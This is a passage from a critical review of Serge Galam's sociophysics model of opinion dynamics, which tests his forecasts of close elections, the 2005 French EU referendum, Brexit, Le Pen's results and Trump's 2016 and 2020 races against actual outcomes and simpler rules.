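| 26 points | +12.1 | +1.7 | −3.1 |
| 40 points | +16.8 | +0.8 | −5.9 |

A researcher could collect polls from many two-way races and check whether larger leads widen by more points in the following weeks. One race would not be enough, because the lead in a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about six points.

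Polling error can also make leads appear to shrink when opinion has not moved, because a poll that overstates a lead by chance will usually be followed by one showing a smaller lead. Researchers can avoid this by sorting races by the size of the lead in one poll and measuring the change between two later polls.

If leads did widen in this way, momentum in news coverage or fundraising could also explain it. Shrinking leads would count against a population dominated by floaters, but Galam could attribute them to a large number of contrarians. The polls can refute the model only if someone commits to values of a, b and c before looking at the polls.

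## Forecasts from 1998 to 2005: close elections, Le Pen and Europe

The evidence Galam cites most often for his model is its record with real votes. Galam's 2008 review claims three successes: Jean-Marie Le Pen's advance in a French presidential election, a run of near-ties in Germany, Italy and Mexico, and the French No to the European constitution in 2005. His 2016 paper on Trump adds Brexit. Four questions help to judge such claims:

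1. Did the forecast appear in print before the vote?
2. Did it name a definite outcome, or only say what would follow under certain conditions?
3. Did data fix the parameters beforehand?
4. Would a simple rule, such as "the side that leads the polls wins", have given the same answer?

An explanation published after the vote may be correct, but such explanations are easy to come up with. A correct forecast is also weak evidence for the equations if a simple rule would have predicted the result equally well.

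### Hung elections

In 2000 George W. Bush won the US presidency by 537 votes in Florida, although Al Gore won the national vote by half a percentage point. In 2002 Germany's two largest parties each took 38.5% of the vote. In a 2003 preprint, Galam attributed both results to contrarians. In his model, fifty-fifty becomes the only attractor once contrarians exceed one sixth of the population. He called the results inevitable and predicted that others like them would become common, because contrarian thinking was spreading.

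This explains the 2000 and 2002 votes after the event and predicts only later ones. *From 2000 Bush-Gore to 2006 Italian elections* adds two later votes. The gap in the German election of 2005 was 0.9 points, and in the Italian election of 2006 Romano Prodi's coalition beat Silvio Berlusconi's by 24,755 votes out of more than 38 million. The 2008 review adds Mexico.

Galam did not predict which countries would have hung elections, how close they would be or how often they would happen, and he had no measurement of c for any country. He concedes in the review that most of his predictions "were general without precise details", and gives the prediction of hung elections as his example.

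The contrarian explanation can still be tested roughly. If contrarians have made a fifty-fifty split an attractor, near-ties should recur in the same country for as long as the contrarians remain, and Galam thought the number of contrarians was growing. The table gives the gap between the two leading candidates, parties or alliances, in percentage points of the national vote.

| Country | Close votes Galam counted | Later national elections |
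|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.5 (2000) | 2.5 (2004), 7.3 (2008), 3.9 (2012), 2.1 (2016), 4.5 (2020), 1.5 (2024) |
| Germany | under 0.1 (2002), 0.9 (2005) | 10.8 (2009), 15.8 (2013), 12.4 (2017), 1.6 (2021), 7.7 (2025) |
| Italy | 0.07 (2006) | 9.3 (2008), 0.4 (2013), 4.3 (2018), 17.7 (2022) |
| Mexico | 0.6 (2006) | 6.6 (2012), 30.9 (2018), 32.3 (2024) |

Only one of the eighteen later elections had a gap below one point, and half had a gap above seven. The American results fit Galam's prediction best. The average gap was 8.6 points in the six presidential elections before 2000 and 3.6 in the six after it. But the elections of 1960 and 1968 were also decided by less than one point, long before anyone proposed a surge of contrarians. Near-ties have occurred elsewhere, as in the Peruvian presidential elections of 2016 and 2021, which had gaps of about a quarter of a point. All these results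 are compatible with a prediction that near-ties will be "common".

Near-ties in large elections are less rare than Galam suggests when he says that a fifty-fifty vote among millions of people looks almost impossible without a special cause. If the gaps in competitive elections were spread evenly between 0 and 10 points, one in ten would be below one point. With dozens of democracies voting every few years, several near-ties per decade would then need no special explanation.

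The American election of 2004 was the first awkward case. Bush beat John Kerry by 2.5 points, and Galam argued that a video by Osama bin Laden, released four days before the vote, had pushed the result away from a tie. He wrote that an election held two weeks later would have been hung again. His own equation makes this doubtful. With 20% contrarians in groups of three, a lead shrinks by a tenth per update, so reducing 2.5 points to the 0.5-point margin of 2000 takes sixteen updates, or more than one a day. With 30% contrarians it takes four, which is possible if an update lasts three days. Galam's explanation depends on the share of contrarians and the length of an update, and nobody had measured either.

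Galam says the opening polls gave the expected winner a substantial lead in each of the hung elections. By the same arithmetic, reducing a five-point lead to Italy's 0.07 points would take 41 updates with 20% contrarians. His highest count for an eight-week campaign is about 19 updates, so at least 23% of Italians would have had to be contrarians.

Chance can move a true tie only slightly. In the equation with 20% contrarians, random variation would typically leave a gap of about 0.04 percentage points among Italy's 38 million voters and 0.02 among the 105 million Americans who voted in 2000. The Italian gap of 0.07 fits, and so does the German gap of 2002, when about 6,000 votes separated the two parties. The American gap of 0.5 is more than twenty times what chance would typically produce, and so is the German gap of 2005. The model could explain these two results only if an earlier lead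 had not quite faded or one side had slightly fewer contrarians than the other.

Another reason Germany and Mexico are poor examples is that neither leading side had half of the population, which is what fifty-fifty means in the model. In Germany the two largest parties had 38.5% each in 2002 and about 35% each in 2005, and the two leading Mexican candidates also had about 35% each. The model doesn't explain why the two leading sides should tie when a quarter or a third of the voters chose neither.

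### The median voter

Economists explained close elections long before sociophysicists did. Harold Hotelling proposed the idea in 1929, and Anthony Downs made it the standard account in 1957. Suppose voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right), and each votes for the nearer of two parties. If the parties stand at 30 and 60, the dividing point is 45, and the left-wing party loses 45 to 55. It can win by moving to 50, which shifts the dividing point to 55. Its rival then has a reason to move as well, and the process ends with both parties next to the median voter, who has half the electorate on each side, so each party gets about half the votes.

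Galam could reply that parties converging on the median voter should have similar programmes, and he stresses that the parties in his hung elections offered radically different ones. But parties at 30 and 70 also split the voters evenly. A near-tie only requires the losing side to adjust its position until it can win, and ordinary competition gives it every reason to do so.

The two accounts differ in what should happen during a campaign. If parties have already adjusted to the voters, the race should be close from the start, whereas contrarians should make an initial lead shrink from week to week. Galam's remark about the opening polls favours the contrarian account, but polls can be wrong, and he reports no poll series for the four elections. Landslides count against both accounts, though less against the older one, since a party can still lose heavily if it misjudges the voters, chooses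 an unpopular candidate or presides over a recession. With contrarians above the threshold in equal shares on both sides, even a large lead should disappear if the campaign is long enough.

### The French referendum of 2005

On 29 May 2005, French voters rejected the treaty establishing a constitution for Europe by 54.7% to 45.3%. The referendum is Galam's best case, but Galam and Jacobs credit that forecast to ties that favour the status quo, and the hung elections to contrarians. These two versions of the model can give conflicting forecasts. Enough contrarians would have produced a near-tie in France, and ties favouring the status quo would have given Berlusconi, who was in office, a comfortable win in Italy. A forecaster has to choose a version before the vote, and Galam's papers on ties and contrarians give no rule for choosing.

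The forecast appeared in *Le Monde*, in an interview whose title means "Mathematics joins the European debate". Galam's 2008 review lists the title twice, under 26 February and 11 April 2005. The February date must be right, because the review also lists a reprint in a Greek newspaper on 3 March. Galam therefore made the forecast three months before the vote, when Yes was well ahead in the polls with around 60%. No first took the lead in the middle of March. Galam calls the forecast his one precise prediction.

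The reasoning is the tie argument applied to a treaty, with evenly split groups ending up at No. With equal shares of the population in groups of one to four, Yes would need 84.7% at the start. From 65%, it runs

0.65 → 0.59 → 0.51 → 0.40 → 0.27 → 0.15 → 0.06

The direction is right, but the speed is far off. Yes actually won 45%, which the equation reaches between the second and third updates, so each update would have to last about five weeks. At two weeks per update, the longest Galam has suggested, the three months after the interview contain six updates, and Yes would have ended at 6%. Inflexibles on the Yes side would slow the fall, but Galam had not yet added them to the equation. The polls also do not show a steady decline. Yes recovered and led in several of them around the beginning of May before falling back, whereas in the equation with these ties any support below 84.7% can only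 fall. The recovery can be treated as an outside shock, but the equation then needs a new starting value.

So the forecast was early and definite, but neither the group sizes nor the tie-breaking bias came from data.

The rule that the leader in the polls wins would have predicted a Yes in February and a No in the last fortnight, so Galam did better in February. A forecast based on France's 1992 referendum on another European treaty, the Maastricht Treaty, would have come closer than the poll rule. Yes began that campaign with a wide lead and ended with 51.0%, so anyone who expected the same loss of support in 2005 would have predicted a close race, though not necessarily a No. Galam deserves credit for predicting a No, but the Maastricht vote is also a problem for his forecast, because the same prejudice in the same country had produced a narrow Yes. In the model, the difference would have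 to come from a higher starting level of support or a shorter debate in 1992, and a forecaster in February 2005 had no way of knowing whether Yes would narrowly win again.

### Brexit and other votes on Europe

The claim about Brexit is based on a warning that Galam published in 2004 and quotes in full in his 2016 paper. He wrote that it would be "rather misleading" to start large public debates in most of the countries concerned, because open debate would turn even a huge pro-European majority into a huge hostile one. He added that this justified governments' reluctance to hold referendums on Europe.

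The warning was in print twelve years before the British vote, but it is conditional and names no country, date or question. Because it concerns most of the European Union, it should be judged on more than one referendum. Here are eight national votes on a European treaty or on membership that followed the warning.

| Vote | Question | Pro-European share |
|---|---|---|
| Spain, February 2005 | Constitution | 77% |
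| France, May 2005 | Constitution | 45% |
| Netherlands, June 2005 | Constitution | 38% |
| Luxembourg, July 2005 | Constitution | 57% |
| Ireland, June 2008 | Lisbon Treaty | 47% |
| Ireland, October 2009 | Lisbon Treaty | 67% |
| Croatia, January 2012 | Joining the EU | 66% |
| United Kingdom, June 2016 | Staying in the EU | 48% |

The pro-European side won four of the eight referendums and lost four, so the warning did no better than chance. Only the Dutch result, with 62% against, comes close to a huge hostile majority. The British result, with 51.9% for Leave, looks more like one of Galam's hung elections.

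Ireland is the hardest case for the model, because the same electorate rejected the Lisbon Treaty in 2008 and accepted it sixteen months later by two to one. Galam holds that the prejudices behind k change only over years or decades, so ties that went to No in 2008 should still have gone to No in 2009. The likelier causes are the guarantees the Irish government had obtained from its European partners and a financial crisis that had made membership look more valuable, both of which lie outside the equation. In the model, such events can raise the initial support for Yes, but the forecast then depends on them rather than on the debate.

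The tie rule is also harder to apply to Brexit than to the French referendum. In 2005 a No vote kept things as they were, so caution and suspicion of Brussels both favored No. In 2016 Britain had belonged to the European Community and then the EU for 43 years, so the status quo was to stay. If tied groups keep what they know, ties should have gone to Remain. The 2004 warning applies only if they went to Leave, which would mean that an older prejudice about the nation outweighed the fear of change. That may have happened, but the model gives no way to tell which prejudice is stronger except by guessing, so someone using the tie rule in early 2016 could have argued for either side.

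### Le Pen in 2002

In the first round of the French presidential election on 21 April 2002, Jacques Chirac won 19.9%, Jean-Marie Le Pen of the far-right National Front 16.9%, and the Socialist prime minister Lionel Jospin 16.2%. Le Pen advanced to the second round and lost to Chirac by 82% to 18%. The abstract of the 2008 review dates Le Pen's first-round result to 2000 and calls it a victory, although he came second. The 2016 paper gives the right year but also calls the result a "victory".

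The 2016 paper cites Galam's article "Crier, mais pourquoi" ("Shouting, but why"), published in *Libération* on 17 April 1998, as the source of the prediction. The review cites it with an earlier article in *Le Monde*, from 30 May 1997, and places both under the voting hierarchy, in which nobody changes opinion. So even on Galam's account, Le Pen's success is not evidence for the model of public debate.

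Galam set out the scenario in the 1997 article, which he wrote between the two rounds of a parliamentary election. The National Front had taken 15% of the vote and could expect almost no seats. France elects one deputy per district in two rounds, and a candidate with too few votes in the first cannot stand in the second. A party without allies therefore wins almost no seats until it is strong enough to come first in many districts at once. Galam estimated this threshold at about 32%. He argued that the Front could rise from 15% to 20% and beyond without visible effect, until a gain of two more points suddenly gave it an absolute majority and made Le Pen prime minister. He compared this with the collapse of the Hungarian communist party, where he supposed internal opposition had grown unseen until it passed about 76%.

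This is a conditional warning about parliament, whereas the 2002 election was presidential, with a single national count and no districts or seats. Le Pen reached the second round with half of the support that Galam's threshold required. His score was no surge, since his party had, according to *The French National Front*, won at least 10% in every national election for more than ten years, with peaks of over 15% in 1995 and 1997. The shock came from the left, where Jospin had won 23.3% in the first round of 1995. In 2002 several other left-wing candidates divided the vote with him, and he finished about 195,000 votes behind Le Pen.

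Assuming that Le Pen would repeat his usual score would have given a forecast off by less than two points. It would not have predicted that he would reach the second round, because that also required forecasting Jospin's collapse. The hierarchy model includes nothing that could be used to forecast that collapse.

Galam's claim that the Front would go from nothing to full power in parliament "without an intermediate stage" turned out to be wrong. In June 2002 the party won 11% of the vote and no seats, as his argument implies. In 2022, by then called the National Rally, it won 89 of the 577 seats after taking 18.7% in the first round, a share at which he had expected it to win almost none. In 2024 the party and its allies took a third of the first-round vote, just above his threshold, but won only about 140 seats, less than half of what a majority requires, after candidates of the left and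 centre withdrew in each other's favour to stop them. Galam had allowed for such pacts in 1997, but only as a way of softening the rule for the parties that make them.

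## Forecasts of Trump in 2016 and 2020 and Le Pen in 2017

Galam finished his paper on Donald Trump on 22 August 2016, a month after the Republican Party had nominated Trump and eleven weeks before the presidential election. Most of the paper explains the nomination, and a short last part is about the November election. Galam was puzzled that Trump kept outraging Republican voters and kept winning their votes.

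### How a shocking statement could win votes

Voters expect a president to have experience and a measured manner, so groups that split evenly over Trump should settle against him. In the model this means k = 0, and even a large following shrinks away once people start to discuss him. Galam argues that Trump avoided this outcome by saying shocking things. A shocking statement first reduces his support, because it appals many of his followers, who leave him without any discussion. But it also activates what Galam calls a frozen prejudice, one that people picked up in childhood and now sincerely reject. The activated prejudice settles ties in Trump's favour, and k jumps from 0 to 1.

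The outrage also gets people arguing. Opponents of the statement want to show their friends that they reject it. Some of these conversations end in a tie, and a group left in doubt sides with Trump, even if nobody in it agrees with the statement. The theory requires a small minority who openly share the prejudice, to keep Trump above the tipping point, and a large majority in whom it is dormant.

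Galam's example puts equal shares of the population in groups of one to four.

| Updates so far | Tie-breaking bias k | Support for Trump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 65.0% |
| 3 | 0 | 39.7% |
| 3, just after the statement | 1 | 16.0% |
| 10 | 1 | 18.0% |
| 18 | 1 | 31.1% |
| 21 | 1 | 51.1% |
| 23 | 1 | 75.2% |

The first three updates repeat the calculation for the French Yes of 2005. The statement then cuts Trump's support to 16.0%, a figure Galam assumes. But the tipping point has also moved, from 84.7% to 15.3%, so Trump is now just above it. His support hardly changes for several updates and then rises sharply.

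In a second example, 10% of people are alone, 30% meet in pairs, 20% in threes, 30% in fours, and 5% each in fives and sixes. The tipping point after the statement is then 16.3%. Trump wins if the statement leaves him with 16.4% support and loses if it leaves him with 16.2%. Galam calls the reversal robust in general and fragile near the tipping point. A pollster would need about half a million respondents to tell these two levels of support apart.

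The statement also has to come at the right moment. In the first example, Trump would have 14.6% after five updates, so a statement made then would come too late even if it drove away no supporters. Seven updates after the statement, he has 18.0%. Another statement that drove away one supporter in six would then put him below the tipping point, and k, already at 1, could not rise any further. This fits badly with the campaign Galam set out to explain, in which Trump made one shocking statement after another. The strategy is much safer if each statement drives away fewer supporters. Starting from 30%, Trump needs four updates to reach a majority instead of eighteen.

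### The primaries as a test

If the theory is right, Trump's support should have fallen sharply after he caused outrage, then recovered slowly. Polls of Republicans show little sign of this. In early December 2015, Trump called for a ban on Muslims entering the United States. His average in national polls was about 30% at the time and higher at the end of the month.

Trump also didn't need to turn a minority into a majority. He won New Hampshire with 35% of the vote and South Carolina with 33%, because several rivals divided the rest, and he took about 45% over the whole primary season. Galam's equation allows only two choices, and a candidate wins by passing 50%. Exit polls from several early primaries also fit the theory poorly. Trump did worse among voters who decided in the last days than among those who had decided long before, whereas the frozen prejudice should have brought him late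 converts.

Galam reports that he presented the model to physicists in Buffalo on 31 March 2016 and in New York on 4 May, that it predicted Trump's nomination, and that both audiences were very sceptical. By 31 March Trump led in delegates and had led the national polls for most of the previous eight months. By 4 May his nomination was almost certain, because Ted Cruz, his strongest rival, had left the race the night before, and John Kasich, his last remaining rival, left that day.

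### The condition attached to November

The August paper calls a Trump victory in the presidential election "still sound despite the negative polls", but Galam writes that to win, Trump "must activate frozen prejudices which are common to a majority of both" parties' voters. The prejudices that had worked in the primaries belonged mostly to Republicans. In an electorate that includes Democrats, activating them would bring k only to about one half, because one part of the population would break ties for Trump and the other against him. At k = 1/2 the side that leads at the start wins, and Hillary Clinton led. Galam adds that Trump would certainly lose if he adopted a more respectable manner.

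The paper does not say which prejudices the two parties share, or how an observer could tell before the vote whether Trump had activated them. This condition makes the forecast compatible with either result, because a win could be taken to show that he had activated the right prejudices and a loss that he had not.

Galam's equation gives Trump a majority at some values of k "in the vicinity" of one half, which Galam says would doom him. If Trump starts at 47%, roughly his two-candidate share in late-August polls, and people talk in groups of four, any k above 0.54 eventually gives him a majority, and k = 0.6 does so in two updates. At k = 1, with groups of one to four, the same start leads to 57% after one update and 70% after two.

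On 8 November Trump won the Electoral College by 304 votes to 227. He received 48.9% of the votes cast for the two main candidates, and his victory depended on fewer than 80,000 votes in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Galam predicted the right winner, but if voters nationwide had settled every tie in Trump's favour, he would have won by a landslide. Late deciders in those three states did prefer Trump, as the theory suggests, but an equally good explanation is the FBI's announcement, eleven days before the vote, that it was examining new emails connected with Clinton.

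In August, Galam wrote that a Trump victory would not prove the model right and that a defeat would not discredit sociophysics. He asked readers to take the trends from his examples, not the numbers. He called the prediction falsifiable, but given its condition, it is hard to see what could have falsified it. Still, he wrote that Trump could win when many commentators dismissed the idea. On the eve of the vote, the poll-based forecast of the website FiveThirtyEight gave Trump only a 29% chance.

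### What Galam said afterwards

Galam's later accounts omit the condition. His interview with the newspaper *Le Figaro* was titled *Comment j'ai prévu Trump* ("How I predicted Trump") (Galam and Jaigu, 2017). In *Marine Le Pen can breach her glass ceiling*, Galam (2017) wrote that he had predicted Trump's "totally unexpected victory" a few months ahead. He repeated the claim in *Unavowed Abstention Can Overturn Poll Predictions* (Galam, 2018), and Toth and Galam listed the election among the model's successes.

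*Will Trump win again in the 2020 election?* states in its abstract that Galam predicted Trump's 2016 victory "against all odds", but it also includes a statement that he did not predict it. The second statement is closer to what Galam wrote in August 2016, when he said that Trump could win and described what Trump would have to do.

### Le Pen in 2017: a calculation about turnout

Marine Le Pen, leader of the National Front, was widely expected to reach the second round of the 2017 French presidential election and lose it. Voters of other parties had usually united against the National Front in second rounds, forming what was known as the Republican Front. In February, two months before the first round, Galam argued that she could win with only 40 to 45% of voting intentions.

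The argument does not use his model of opinion dynamics. It has no discussion groups, ties or inflexibles, and nobody changes sides. It concerns only how many of the people who tell a pollster that they support a candidate go on to vote. Let I be Le Pen's share of voting intentions, x the share of her supporters who vote, and y the share of her opponent's supporters who vote. She wins if xI is larger than y(1 − I), which means

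I > y/(x + y)

Take 1,000 people, of whom 420 intend to vote for Le Pen and 580 for her opponent. If 90% of her supporters vote, she gets 378 votes. If 65% of the others vote, her opponent gets 377. Galam's paper gives four cases:

| Le Pen's voting intentions | Her supporters who vote | Her opponent's supporters who vote | Le Pen's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 90% | 65% | 50.07% |
| 44% | 90% | 70% | 50.25% |
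| 45% | 85% | 69.5% | 50.02% |
| 43% | 85% | 69.5% | 47.99% |

Galam expected such a gap because many of Le Pen's opponents also disliked the candidate they would have to vote for, François Fillon on the right or Emmanuel Macron in the centre. They would tell pollsters that they would vote against her and then stay at home or cast a blank ballot, which he called unavowed abstention. Le Pen's supporters would vote out of conviction. *How Marine Le Pen could win the French presidential election*, published in The Conversation, acknowledges that pollsters cannot measure abstention that people conceal.

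The algebra is correct, but a large enough turnout gap would let almost any candidate win. A candidate with 30% of voting intentions would win if 90% of their supporters voted and fewer than 38% of the rival's did. The forecast therefore depends on how large a gap is realistic. Galam called his scenarios plausible in the light of polls, but he cited no earlier second round with a turnout gap of 15 to 25 points.

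The turnout gap that Le Pen needed grew as the vote approached. McIntyre (2017), in *French election*, reported nine days before the second round that Macron led by 59 to 41. With that lead, if 90% of Le Pen's supporters voted, she could win only if fewer than 63% of Macron's did. According to The Local, an English-language news site in France, Galam insisted that he was describing a possibility, not predicting her victory. He had put it more strongly in his paper, writing that abstention moved her election from improbable to "quite possible".

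### Why Le Pen did worse than the polls

On 7 May 2017 Le Pen won 33.9% of the valid votes and Macron 66.1%. The last polls had given her 37 to 38%. In March 2018 Galam concluded that unavowed abstention had indeed occurred, but at her expense.

Galam reached this conclusion by treating the last polls as exact. Of all ballots cast, 30.0% were for Le Pen, 58.5% were for Macron, and 11.5% were blank or invalid. If 38% had intended to vote for Le Pen and 62% for Macron, then 79% of her supporters and 94% of his did so. Galam interprets these shortfalls as hidden abstention of 21% among her supporters and 6% among his.

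But the same calculation implies that Le Pen's supporters cast about 70% of the blank and invalid ballots, although Galam had argued in 2017 that the reluctant voters were Macron's. He attributes the reversal to the candidates' television debate in the last week of the campaign, in which Le Pen came across as aggressive and badly informed. In a survey of 1,157 viewers that he cites, 14% changed their voting intentions after the debate. Macron gained 3.5 points overall and Le Pen lost 3.1.

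A simpler explanation is that the last polls overestimated Le Pen by about four points. If 34% of those who voted had intended to choose her, both camps carried out their intentions equally often and hidden abstention is not needed to explain the result. We cannot tell from the official count which explanation is right, because it does not show what people who cast blank ballots had told pollsters. Galam also suggests that press coverage of his warning persuaded some reluctant voters to turn out for Macron, but he does not measure this effect. With both explanations available, no result could refute the idea of unavowed abstention.

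In the 2018 article, Galam adds that his model of opinion dynamics, like the polls, had predicted that Le Pen would lose. The February paper doesn't mention this. The forecast was correct, but it is weak evidence for the model because anyone who followed the polls would have made the same forecast.

### Trump against Biden in 2020

In October 2020, Galam posted a paper predicting, without conditions, that Trump would beat Joe Biden in that year's presidential election. Nearly all analysts expected Biden to win.

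The argument from 2016 no longer applied because, according to *Will Trump win again in the 2020 election?*, Trump's outbursts had lost their power to shock and so would not activate frozen prejudices. By the logic of the August 2016 paper, he should therefore lose, but Galam brought in other forces. Ties would now depend on ordinary prejudices that could help either side, mainly fear of the other candidate's policies and people's attitudes to danger. After four years of Trump's presidency, many voters had also become inflexible for or against him. Galam used the equation for groups of four with inflexibles and a tie-breaking bias, and argued that the balance of these forces in each state would decide its result.

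The 2020 forecast therefore tested a different part of the theory from the one that brought Galam attention in 2016. It failed, but neither success nor failure could have settled whether the idea of frozen prejudices is right.

To predict a winner from the equation, Galam needed the share of inflexibles on each side and the value of k. He had no survey of either, so he relied on his impressions of the campaign, which he called "my rough estimates". In his worked cases, an error of one point in estimating either side's inflexibles can change the predicted winner.

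Biden won by 306 electoral votes to 232 and took the national popular vote by 4.5 points, or seven million votes. *Will Trump win again in the 2020 election?* was still under review at a journal, and Galam added a foreword and a closing note about its failed forecast. He deserves credit for publishing the forecast and acknowledging that it failed, which few forecasters do.

### The referee's objection

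A referee objected that the values Galam had used in the equation did not come from data. Galam replied that no such data exist, and pointed out how narrowly Biden had won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin. In a talk in July 2021, he used the close result to defend the model. He described his forecast as a Trump victory "at the edge", and said a massive Biden victory would have meant that the model lacked some basic element. Since Biden had also won narrowly, he argued, the model had "proven robust" and only the estimates were wrong.

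Trump lost Arizona by about 10,500 votes, Georgia by 11,800 and Wisconsin by 20,700. If he had won all three states, each candidate would have had 269 electoral votes, and the House of Representatives would have chosen the president, with one vote for each state's delegation. Republicans controlled most delegations, so about 43,000 more votes for Trump across the three states would probably have made Galam's forecast correct.

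The reply about data is only partly right. Nobody had measured k, but Galam could have roughly estimated each side's share of inflexibles from polls that ask voters whether their choice is final. In any case, missing data are a reason to publish a range of possible results instead of naming a winner.

Better data would not have fixed the forecast in the closest states. Biden won Arizona by 0.3 points. If 60% of voters are inflexible, predicting the winner of a race that close requires knowing the difference between the two candidates' shares of inflexibles to within a tenth of a point. Measuring it that precisely would take a survey of about three million people, in a state where 3.4 million voted.

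The claim of robustness is weaker still. If the model allows either candidate to win near fifty-fifty, a close result cannot confirm it, since a narrow win for either Trump or Biden would have counted as a success. Only a landslide would have counted against the model, and no candidate has won the national vote by ten points since Ronald Reagan in 1984. The equation also adds little to the prediction of a close race. Galam assumed that both sides had large and nearly equal numbers of inflexibles, and with that assumption the equation always gives a result near 50%. Anyone who noticed that the country was deeply and evenly divided would have expected the same.

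Galam's expectation of a tight race was closer to the result than the polls, which gave Biden an average lead of about eight points, nearly twice the lead he won by. Toth and Galam write that the prediction "failed by a short margin", but they count only the gap in the decisive states. The equation describes the share of a population that supports each side, and Biden's nationwide lead was larger than any in a US presidential election since 2008.

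### Since 2020

Galam seems to have published no forecast for the 2024 American election or the French presidential election due in 2027. In a review that lists predictions of American elections from opinion models, Starnini and colleagues cite Galam for 2020 and a different group for 2024.

*Application of the Three-Group Model to the 2024 US Elections* (Kaufman, Kaufman and Diep, 2025) uses a different model from Galam's. It divides voters into Democrats, Republicans and Independents, and gives each voter a position between −1 (far left) and +1 (far right). Voters respond to the average position of their own group and of the other groups, with random variation like that caused by heat in a magnet. Voters below −1/3 or above +1/3 vote for the candidate on their side, and the rest do not vote. The model has no small discussion groups, majority rule or tie-breaking bias.

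This model gives the Republicans 51.4% of the two-party vote, against an actual 50.8%. The journal received the article in June 2025, seven months after the election, so the result is an explanation rather than a forecast, although the strengths of influence came from a 2022 article. Democrats are the largest group in the model, so a Republican victory depends on the assumption that Independents turn against the party in power. These Independents resemble the contrarians of Borghesi and Galam, who oppose whoever leads nationally. The result has no other bearing on Galam's model.

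The table applies to Galam's forecasts from 2016 to 2020 the same four tests as to the earlier ones.

| Forecast | In print before the vote? | Definite outcome? | Parameters from data? | Choice of the poll leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump wins the Republican nomination, 2016 | No, but presented in two talks | Yes, by Galam's account | No | Trump | Correct |
| Trump can win the presidency, 2016 | Yes | No, conditional on prejudices shared by both parties | No | Clinton | Trump won, with 48.9% of the two-party vote |
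| Le Pen can win through unequal turnout, 2017 | Yes | No, a possibility | No, assumed turnout rates | Macron | Le Pen lost, with 33.9% |
| Le Pen loses, according to the opinion model, 2017 | Not in the February paper; reported in 2018 | Yes | None reported | Macron | Correct |
| Trump wins narrowly, 2020 | Yes | Yes | No, personal impressions | Biden | Wrong |
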